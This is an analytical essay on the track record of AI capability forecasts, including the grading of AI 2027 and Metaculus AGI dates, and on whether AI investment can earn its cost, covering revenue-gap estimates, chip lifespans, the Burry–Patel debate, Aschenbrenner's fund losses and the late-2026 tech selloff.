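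One of the four questions was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The experts' Brier score of 0.84 was better than the superforecasters' 0.95, but a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both.

In a 2024 paper, David Owen of Epoch AI fitted curves to the scores of smaller language models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The predictions were typically off by 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and by 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. The error was smaller for the average because errors on different tasks partly cancel. When frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a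 year, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half, so Owen's result applies to forecasts roughly that far ahead.

His method also requires the forecaster to know how much compute the next model will use, which developers now rarely disclose. The best models already score near the maximum on BIG-Bench Hard. His finding that average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tests has held up better than his curves.

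By 2025, forecasters were no longer always too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines an AI Digest survey of expectations for that year. Respondents expected the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by December, but it reached 81%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

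Forecasts were again too cautious in 2026. In April and May, the median expert on FRI's standing panel forecast that the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR's chart showed Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Marcus and Naam put the same model at about four hours, which would already exceed the forecast.

The panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 was defensible. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 27 minutes, and reaching 3.4 hours from there takes a doubling every four and a half months. But Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes about seven months ahead of that trend, so the median left room for an improvement of only 10% in the rest of the year. Even the old seven-month doubling time would have raised the figure from 3 hours 6 minutes to nearly 7 hours by the end of December. The question closes on 31 December,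 and the panel's median will almost certainly prove too low.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Early in 2026, the authors graded its numerical predictions for 2025. They compared the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule.

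The scenario greatly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Compute grew mostly on schedule. Across all categories, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The scenario's final sequence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At that rate, the 21 months become 32 (21 divided by 0.65), which moves the start to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end from December 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected compute and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they moved the whole period later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

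The 65% depends on how the scores are averaged. Across the 15 individual predictions, instead of the categories, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which they consider a poor guide to how capable the models are. I find that reasonable, but they were grading their own predictions, and a reader with no view on the weighting should treat the grade as a range.

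Time horizon forecasts are harder to grade because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. The 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve from the same model. The corrected curve is the right one for improving the model, but graders should use the graph that readers saw, because otherwise forecasters could erase their misses by correcting their forecasts afterwards.

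In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the AI 2027 scenario's timing resembled Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, their forecasts had moved past 2027. If progress turns out slower than the scenario, that therefore counts against the scenario more than against its authors' stated expectations.

### The dates move out and back

Those expectations changed considerably over the next year. The rows in the table use different milestones, so they are not strictly comparable. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher is roughly the equivalent for its human researchers.

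| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the authors) |

In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors had pushed back their date for superintelligence to 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be "going somewhat slower" than in the scenario. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his date for the automated coder up from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

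In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasting method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explained that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, so they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers inside AI companies. Their forecast dates barely moved. Changing methods partway through a forecasting record makes the record harder to grade, because a later success may be due to either method.

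METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this estimate into a 1.7-times acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In early 2026 they had judged AI's contribution to research to be behind schedule. Their most aggressive forecast, then less than three months old, had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%.

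Others were surprised too. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

A good forecaster may revise her estimates up and down. If she gives an event 30% today and thinks she is equally likely to give it 50% or 10% next month, her forecasts are consistent. If she already expects to give it 50% next month, she should give it 50% now. Repeated revisions in one direction are more worrying than revisions in both directions, because they suggest that the forecaster keeps underreacting to new evidence. Sarma and colleagues describe such a run across the wider field, with surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all moving towards earlier dates over five years.

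The size of the November revision is open to question. One of the methods behind it keeps only the simulated futures in which AI has sped up progress by 1.7 times, and in those the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. But those futures come from the far tail of a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why. If the model's structure is at fault, I would trust its tail least. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

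In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that people who sharply revised their forecasts after one report should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been describing the acceleration all along. The complaint is fair if the companies' claims were credible at the time, but outsiders had reasons to discount them.

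### Forecasts about use in the world

Predictions about adoption have a different record. In 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it provided about 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. Sceptics who thought driverless cars would never work were also wrong, but an investor who believed Zimmer's date could have run out of money long before Waymo reached that scale.

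Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues, plan treatment and take responsibility for mistakes, so software that reads scans well replaces only part of the job.

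Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. *AI 2027* more cautiously predicted that agents would be impressive but unreliable and that general personal assistants would struggle to find users. Its authors judge this broadly right. Programming agents did much better, and use of Claude Code grew more than tenfold in three months of 2025. Even programmers' impressions were a poor guide to how much the tools helped. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's trial of early-2025 AI tools, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

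These forecasts tend to be early partly because they leave out the delay between a model becoming capable of a job and its widespread use. Getting permits and insurance, building new software, retraining staff and persuading customers can only make adoption later. If a model can do a job in 2028 and adoption takes five years, a forecast of mass replacement in 2028 is five years early, even though it was right about when the model could do the job.

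The need for reliability adds to the delay, because a benchmark score can approach 100% long before a regulator is satisfied. If a fleet of self-driving cars made 250,000 trips a week and completed 99.9% of them without serious trouble, it would still get into serious trouble 250 times a week.

Many of the people who made the early forecasts were also selling something, which is a reason to trust their forecasts less. But the pattern has exceptions. Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue, which also depends on how much people use AI. It is too early to check some of the largest claims about jobs, including Dario Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

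### Why general-AI dates on Metaculus slipped

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and its question about when the first general AI system will arrive is among the most quoted in the field. In March 2025, a review for 80,000 Hours gave the community's median date as 2031. By late July 2026, the median had moved later, to October 2032, even though benchmark scores and time horizons had risen quickly in between.

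The wording of the question explains part of this. A single system has to pass a long adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a human. It must also score well on MMLU and on a set of programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car. The question resolves only when one system meets all four conditions, so further gains in programming can't bring the date forward if the robotics condition is the last one met.

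Suppose an outcome requires four independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met by 2030. The chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If three of them then become certain but disappointing news lowers the fourth to 35%, the overall chance falls to 35%, even though three of the four changes were good news.

Forecast dates also move later as time passes. If forecasters think that general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, their median date is always about six and a half years away. Each year without it pushes that date back by a year, even if they have learned nothing discouraging. Metaculus's median moved by roughly as much time as had passed between the two readings, as one would expect if forecasters' estimate of the time remaining had hardly changed. They might still have been wrong not to shorten that estimate.

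Sarma and colleagues say that, over a longer period, forecast dates for such questions have moved from about 50 years away to about five. They also describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some gap is reasonable, since firms need time to adopt machines, but 69 years seems far too long if machines can do everything better. The answers evidently depend heavily on the wording, so an investor who quotes one of these dates should also quote the question.

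### The forecasts that people remember

Any collection of past trends over-represents those that continued. Computer processors' clock speeds rose exponentially for decades and then nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s, but people illustrating the power of extrapolation usually choose a different measure of processor progress. If 100 trends look equally good today and 50 of them stall, a historian who later studies only the 50 that continued would conclude that extrapolation always works. Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies raises a milder version of this problem.

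Researchers also choose benchmarks on which they expect scores to rise. They pay little attention to a test on which every model scores zero for years, and they replace tests that models have mastered. Most benchmarks in use at any time are therefore in the middle of their curves, where scores rise fastest. The AI Futures Project could not grade *AI 2027* on most of the tests the group now considers important, because those tests didn't exist when the forecast was written.

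Selection can also make individual forecasters look more accurate than they are. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year sketch of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. He deserves credit for making such specific predictions in advance. But many people were making predictions in 2021, and his became famous because they did well. His later forecasts are a fairer test, because people were already watching when he made them.

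Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same charts and each other's posts. If *n* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about three. When METR's November report moved the AI Futures authors, Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Paul Christiano towards earlier dates, it would be wrong to count this as three confirmations. They had all reacted to one estimate.

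### How far ahead extrapolation has worked

Extrapolation has been most accurate over about a year to eighteen months, for averages over many tasks and for the growth of compute. Examples include Owen's forecasts, which had 6-point errors, and the first year of the Epoch Capabilities Index projection. Projections of time horizons have been a little less accurate, and those that used recent data came within about a factor of two after a year.

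Forecasts for single benchmarks have sometimes been badly wrong even within a year. The 2021 forecasters missed the MATH score by nearly 38 points after ten months, and their forecast for 2025 was more than 40 points too low. Extrapolating from past trends works poorly when a new method arrives.

Too few AI forecasts made three to five years ahead have been graded to use for calibration, and most of those about adoption predicted it too early. No AGI forecasts have been graded, because AGI hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions of when AGI would arrive, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

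## Working out whether better AI will pay

Forecasters can project AI capability about a year ahead with tolerable errors, but investors profit from a better model only if it is more useful and firms adopt it and keep paying for it. The sellers also need a margin over their running costs, and that margin has to repay what they spent on chips and buildings. The evidence from 2026 is very strong on revenue, mixed on usefulness and adoption, and thin on margins and returns.

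### From written code to used software

Programming is the best place to test the first two links, because AI is most advanced there and developers leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public data from the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's internal records of AI use, covering more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-adopters from the same year would have been unreliable, because many were probably using AI privately.

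AI coding tools came in three generations, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

The researchers attribute the shrinkage to people, who still review the code and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. One stage of production with that elasticity can be written as

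*Y* = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *Y* is output, *A* is the code coming in, *H* is human effort, and the equal weights are invented. Both inputs start at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8 raises output by 24%, and raising it to infinity raises output by only 26%. On these numbers, an AI that writes code still faster is worth almost nothing extra, while an AI that can take over the reviewing is worth a great deal. The economic value of capability may therefore arrive in jumps even when capability itself rises smoothly.

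Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new applications appeared, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the tools may be most valuable.

Adoption is growing fastest in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" usually covers a small part of the business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026), which reports a sample of 1,719 responses collected in May and early June, found that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT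 and 3% in manufacturing.

ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* (2026) notes that 37% of firms reported any effect on earnings, the same share as the year before. This is discouraging, but the share doesn't measure the size of the effect. A firm that gained 1% in profit from AI last year and 5% this year counts once in each survey, so the benefit could have grown fivefold without changing the share. But few companies seem able to say how large their benefit is. A Goldman Sachs analysis of first-quarter earnings calls found that 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity, while 2% quantified AI's effect on their earnings.

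Slow adoption is normal for an important technology. In 1900, only 5% of mechanical power in factories was electric, and it took another 30 years to reach 80%. The people who financed power stations could wait some of that time for demand to grow. Owners of AI chips have less time, because they expect the chips to earn money for only five or six years.

### Revenue that may not last

Sceptics have had the most trouble with revenue. When David Cahn of Sequoia Capital wrote *AI's $600B Question* (2024), OpenAI had most of the industry's revenue, at $3.4 billion a year. In July 2026, he reported a rumour that Anthropic alone had reached a run rate of $60 billion, and wrote that everyone should be in awe of it. Analysts expect Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2026 to be $54.7 billion. In January, Patel said he would be surprised if the AI labs' combined revenue for 2026 was less than $40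 billion or more than $200 billion. Anthropic alone has probably passed the lower figure.

It is less certain whether customers will keep paying. Alberto (2026), in *The State of AI, 2026*, calls much of what they pay now "honeymoon revenue". Large customers mostly buy through APIs, which they can stop using at once, and many are trying coding agents seriously for the first time. Much of the rest comes from AI start-ups that depend on the same boom. Uber capped spending on AI after its employees used up the 2026 budget by April, and Microsoft cancelled its internal licences for Claude Code.

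Those cuts may reflect strong demand, since employees who use up a year's budget in four months evidently want the product. But if their employer is paying for 180% more commits and getting only 30% more releases, it will eventually want to spend less.

### What the spending has to earn

Since September 2023, Cahn has estimated how much revenue would justify the AI industry's spending. He takes Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue and doubles it, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubles the result, because he assumes that the companies selling AI need a 50% margin. His July update, *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), puts the chips at about $375 billion, the data centres at $750 billion and the required revenue at $1.5 trillion. His earlier estimates of the required revenue were $200 billion in 2023, $600 billion in 2024 and $840 billion in 2025.

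Newer figures give a higher answer. On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, or $463 billion at an annual rate. Doubling that twice gives $1.85 trillion. This is somewhat too high for Cahn's purpose, because Nvidia also sells products that are not used in data centres.

People often take these numbers for the revenue that AI must earn each year. In fact each one is the revenue that a single year's data centres must earn over their whole lives. Suppose that each year's purchases earn their keep evenly over the following five years. In 2027, customers would then have to pay

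(200 + 600 + 840 + 1,500) / 5 = $628 billion

for everything bought from 2023 to 2026. That is less frightening than $1.5 trillion, though it is still more than ten times what analysts expect Anthropic to take in this year.

*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, an October 2026 article by econjared, reaches a similar estimate more formally. It uses a discounted cash flow model, which counts a dollar received later as worth less than a dollar today. Since 2024, the six companies it covers (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI and earned $277 billion from it. In the next year they would need to earn $520 billion from AI to be on course to break even, or $850 billion to be on course to match the return on their existing businesses. That is roughly three to four and a half times what they earned from AI this year. The agreement with Cahn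 is partly luck, since his figure counts what final customers pay, while this one counts what the six companies receive, including payments from AI labs in which they own stakes.

The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade* gets a much larger number for the long run. It assumes that companies keep spending $750 billion a year on AI equipment that lasts six years, so yearly depreciation (the loss of value they charge against profit) eventually reaches $750 billion too. It adds $1.5 trillion for power, staff and sales, because other costs are about twice depreciation at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. With total costs of $2.25 trillion, companies would need revenue of $3 trillion a year to earn a 25% operating margin. Cahn's method would require $1.5 trillion in the same steady state. Most of the difference comes from the AWS cost ratio, which may be a poor guide because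 expensive chips probably make up more of the cost of an AI data centre than of an ordinary one.

The life of the chips matters about as much as any of this. To earn a return *r* on an investment *K* that lasts *n* years, with the same income each year, the owner needs

annual income = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

after running costs. Take one year's spending of $750 billion, and use econjared's assumption that 60% goes on equipment and 40% on buildings that last 39 years. With a required return of 10%, the buildings need to bring in $31 billion a year. The equipment needs much more.

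| Assumption about the equipment | First-year income needed from equipment | Including buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts six years and earns the same each year | $103 billion | $134 billion |
| Lasts three years and earns the same each year | $181 billion | $212 billion |
| Lasts six years but earns 30% less each year | $193 billion | $224 billion |

The last row shows that an owner can do just as badly with chips that run perfectly for six years as with chips that wear out sooner, if newer chips keep pushing down the price of the work they do. Arguments about chip life tend to focus on when the chips wear out or when accountants write them off.

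### The case for paying anyway

In the January debate, Patel argued that predictions of AI capability are more useful to investors than current revenue, which he considers a weak guide, and that the rest depends on whether AI keeps improving quickly. There is good reason to agree, because a model that can reliably finish a ten-minute task sells as a tool, at the price of software, while one that can finish a month's work could sell for something closer to an employee's salary. Sales data for the first model would not reveal the demand for the second.

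Anthropic's growth is some evidence for this. Cahn now sees a clearer way to make money from data centres than he did in 2023, and he credits AI coding. He also thinks companies sped up their spending again in 2026 because agents could work for longer. Capability rose before the money came in, though this is only one case and programmers were unusually eager customers. Still, sceptics who extrapolated from 2024 revenue missed this growth.

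The potential market is also very large. Patel points out that large technology companies used to compete for advertising, worth about $400 billion a year, and can now compete for labour, worth tens of trillions. Companies have eagerly adopted this reasoning. *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) ridicules SpaceX for claiming a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion. AI for businesses makes up $22.7 trillion of that, which is about 70% of the annual output of the United States.

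An addressable market is what people now spend on things that a product might replace. A seller who charges far less for the replacement will collect far less than that. Suppose the labour that AI might replace costs $30 trillion a year. An AI industry that charged as much as the workers it replaced could collect $1.5 trillion by doing 5% of the work. If it charged a tenth as much, it would have to do half the work to collect the same amount. Burry gives the example of a $50 software licence that replaces a $500 one, which helps productivity but shrinks the market.

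Patel replies that Burry assumes a fixed amount of work to be done. When something becomes ten times cheaper, people may buy more than ten times as much of it, and then revenue grows. Who is right depends on how strongly demand responds to price in each market, which neither of them can settle by argument. Early evidence from app marketplaces favours Burry, because supply rose and use didn't, but people who make phone apps earn only a small share of the world's wages.

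Leopold Aschenbrenner is the clearest example of the bullish view. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI until it dismissed him in April 2024, and a few weeks later published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting rapid progress towards AGI and a huge need for chips, electricity and data centres. In a letter of 24 November 2026 to his hedge fund's investors, he forecast that the leading labs' combined revenue run rate would exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) gives his projections for Anthropic alone as $420 billion under restrictive assumptions and $1.2 trillion under looser ones.

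Analysts expect Anthropic's full-year revenue for 2027 to be $130 billion. If revenue grew steadily from $54.7 billion in 2026, the run rate at the end of 2027 would be about $194 billion. His cautious case is a little over twice that, and his optimistic case is about six times.

Aschenbrenner calls Anthropic "shockingly cheap", which is reasonable on his own forecast. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and ended its first day worth about $1.76 trillion. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year for five years needs it to be worth $2.83 trillion by the end of that period. If investors in 2031 pay 25 times annual profit, and profit is a quarter of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $450 billion. Analysts' figures leave it four years to grow from $130 billion to that level, while Aschenbrenner's cautious case has it nearly there by the end of 2027. A buyer who agrees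 with the analysts is paying a roughly fair price for rapid growth. To earn much more than 10% a year, the buyer needs Anthropic to do better than the price already assumes, so progress in AI and even success for the company are not enough on their own.

### Burry's escalator

Burry objects that an AI company can deliver everything it promises and still make nobody rich. He gives the example of a department store that Warren Buffett owned in the late 1960s. When the store across the street installed an escalator, Buffett's had to install one too. Both stores spent the money and neither gained an advantage, while shoppers got the benefit. Burry thinks most AI spending will turn out this way, because when AI makes a firm more productive, its rivals will have bought the same AI.

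The same logic applies to the labs. Patel, who is on the other side of the argument, is surprised that the top three AI companies keep changing places every few months. He adds that a lab can earn high margins only while progress stays fast, because customers won't pay much more for a model than a replacement would cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching a fixed benchmark score has been falling at least ninefold a year. A new model is therefore scarce for only a few months after its release before it becomes close to a commodity.

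Cahn argued in 2024 that data centre owners have less pricing power than a railway between two cities, because there's only so much room for tracks, while anyone with money can open another data centre and rent out chips by the hour. Competition in such businesses tends to push prices down to the cost of running the equipment, as it does for airlines. Fast progress in AI models helps the labs keep their margins, but fast progress in chips makes existing chips less valuable, so investors who treat AI as a single bet may own some assets that lose value as the technology advances.

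Burry's preferred measure is return on invested capital, a company's operating profit after tax divided by the money invested in the business. Software companies used to score very high on it because they needed little equipment. Now that they are buying millions of chips, he expects the ratio to fall until 2035 and their share prices to fall as a result.

Patel asked why anyone should prefer a small business with a high return on capital to a large one with a lower return. Suppose a company earns $30 a year on $100 of capital, then invests another $100 that earns $15. Its return on capital falls from 30% to 22.5%, but if the new money cost 10% a year, shareholders are $5 a year better off. If the new investment earns only $6, they are $4 a year worse off. Return on capital falls in both cases, so the fall is a poor guide to whether the investment was worthwhile. Burry's answer used the better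 test, which is whether the spending earns more than it costs, but he had to rely on the absence of good numbers, saying, "No one is pointing to numbers that work. Yet."

He also argued that the lifespan of chips is a problem for investors either way. If chips last five or six years, customers will need fewer of them, which should worry Nvidia's shareholders. If they last two or three, Microsoft's shareholders should worry, because the profits of the companies that bought the chips will collapse. The dilemma weakens if demand for compute grows fast enough to keep both old and new chips in use, as the companies are counting on.

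Lenders may bear some of the losses. Burry says private credit funds finance much of the construction and treat the assets as if they will last two decades, while the technology companies that rent them can leave every four or five years.

He said he would change his mind if, for example, AI applications brought in $500 billion or more in revenue, or AI agents displaced millions of jobs at the biggest companies, though he added that even with that displacement he wouldn't know who had a lasting advantage. Patel granted that the profits might all go to customers, and said that this sounded great to him. Almost everyone would benefit from that outcome except the investors who funded the AI.

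### Right about AI, wrong about July

Aschenbrenner's fund, also called Situational Awareness, shows that returns can depend only loosely on whether a forecast is correct. It started in 2024 with about $225 million. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) reports that it returned 193% after fees in 2025, then another 439% in the first half of 2026. Its assets were reportedly about $45 billion in early July, including private holdings and borrowed money.

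In July, shares in AI hardware fell sharply and the fund lost 67%. Its banks demanded more collateral, and on 30 July it sold most of its listed shares to another hedge fund, Citadel, in one block. Some of those shares rose by 20% or more that day. The Financial Times described the episode as the largest dollar loss in hedge fund history, according to Protos' *Leopold Aschenbrenner is back to losing money in AI stocks* (2026).

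Sources disagree about how much the fund had borrowed. Protos reports leverage of up to 400%, at which a 25% fall in the shares wipes out the investors' money. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports that the fund owned shares worth 1.6 times its capital and had bet against shares worth the same as its capital. Even with this lower leverage, the fund would lose 68% of its capital if the shares it owned fell by 30% and those it had bet against rose by 20% (1.6 × 30% + 20%). Some of its main holdings fell by more than half that month, and several software companies it had bet against rose by up to 50%.

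The fund lost 65% after fees over the full third quarter. It was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, the latest result known. By then, $100 invested at the start of 2025 had grown to about $550, but $100 invested at the start of July had shrunk to $35. The fund was far larger in July than in 2025, so the published return overstates what the average dollar invested earned.

In *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*, Sen quotes from the letter, in which the fund admits that, although many of its predictions came true, it also learned how badly it could be wrong and how "merciless" the market is when that happens. Aschenbrenner blames the borrowing, not the thesis. He has repaid the loans and promised never again to risk the fund's existence. His diagnosis seems right but incomplete. The thesis was about which shares to own as well as about AI, and a fund without debt would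 still have lost heavily that July. He estimates that the fund would have lost more than 50% that month even if he had managed the positions better.

He went back to buying AI shares in September. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) lists the fund's holdings at the end of that month, including a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. SharonAI's shares fell by 58% in October. The filing doesn't show whether he had sold by then.

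### Shares fell while capability rose

That October fall was the start of a wider one. By the time Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, was about 13% below its early-October peak, and an index of chipmakers had lost 27%. The worst day was 5 November, when the broader Nasdaq index fell 5.5%. Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in value that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026). On the same day, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Two weeks later, it reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

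The reasons investors gave had little to do with the quality of AI. The Democratic Party had just won the midterm elections, and The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports fears that the party would delay data centres, which many communities dislike. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. Interest rates had risen in late summer, making it harder for smaller data-centre companies to borrow, and the cost of insuring the debt of one of them, CoreWeave, reached a record high. AMD's shares fell 15% even though it had just reported that its data-centre sales had more than doubled.

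Bank of America surveyed fund managers from 6 to 12 November. The net share of managers holding more technology stocks than their benchmark dropped from 37% to 12%, the steepest monthly fall since June 2006. A record net 38% said companies were overinvesting. CNA reports that 52% expected at least one of the giant cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only about 3% predicted a recession.

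Prices can fall a long way without anyone changing their mind about the technology. A standard formula values a company whose profits grow forever at a steady rate as

price = next year's profit / (required return − growth rate)

With a required return of 9% and growth of 6%, the price is 33 times profit. If higher interest rates raise the required return to 10%, the price falls by a quarter, to 25 times profit, even if the sales forecast stays the same. A data centre is also worth 9% less today if every dollar of its profit arrives a year late and investors require a 10% return.

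The fall shows that buying AI shares isn't a bet on capability alone. It's no evidence that capability has stalled, and only slight evidence that the spending will lose money. Investors were reacting to costs, permits and debt, which all affect the return, but six weeks earlier they had been paying much higher prices for the same companies, so at least one of those judgments was wrong. Professionals still disagree. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs strategists expect the S&P 500 share index to rise 17% over the next year, while Bank of America's strategist thinks investors aren't yet frightened enough for the index to be worth buying.

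Investors also bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest public offering on record. On 27 November the shares stood 11% above the offer price. In a poll at an AI industry summit that month, Newcomer found that 80% of respondents thought the industry was in a bubble, most likely to deflate next year or later. Almost all respondents were nonetheless optimistic about Anthropic's listing. Many of them presumably expect to sell before the bubble deflates, though they can't all do so.

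### What interest rates might reveal

Long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, might show what investors expect from AI more clearly than share prices, which mix many things together. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish first published the case for using them in January 2023. They argue that real rates should be high if people expect AI either to go very well or to end in catastrophe.

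People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead in twenty years have less reason to save too. In both cases lenders become scarcer and the rate rises. In the simplest model,

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer the present for its own sake, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Share prices lack this convenient property, because a boom raises profits and interest rates together, with opposite effects on the price, and the profits may go to companies that nobody can buy shares in.

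The table uses invented values of 1% for ρ and 1 for γ. "Explosive growth" means annual growth jumps from 2% to 10% after ten years.

| What people expect over 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year and no catastrophe | 3.0% |
| Explosive growth, for certain | 8.3% |
| A 20% chance of explosive growth | 3.6% |
| A 20% chance of human extinction | 3.7% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found, using inflation-linked bonds from several countries, that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Because long-term real rates were low when they first wrote, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI of either kind within about 30 years, and that anyone confident that it would arrive by then should expect to profit from a rise in rates.

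Near-certainty about explosive growth would have an unmistakable effect on interest rates, but in the table a 20% chance of it moves the rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Government borrowing or a change in monetary policy can easily do as much. Low rates are therefore good evidence against a market consensus that AI will transform the economy soon, but they do little to show that investors don't see a substantial minority chance of it.

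The model also assumes that everyone shares the same future. Someone who expects AI to take her job, and the gains to go to shareholders, has reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Someone who thinks money will buy much better things after AI arrives, such as extra decades of healthy life, also has reason to save more. The trade that should correct a mistaken price is unattractive too. An investor who sells bonds because he foresees extinction will not live to collect the profit. An investor who foresees a boom in fifteen years may run out of money in five.

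Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested a related prediction in a 2025 paper by looking at American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple economic model, this would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. That may be right, but it's at least as likely that the model leaves out something important, such as workers' fear for their wages.

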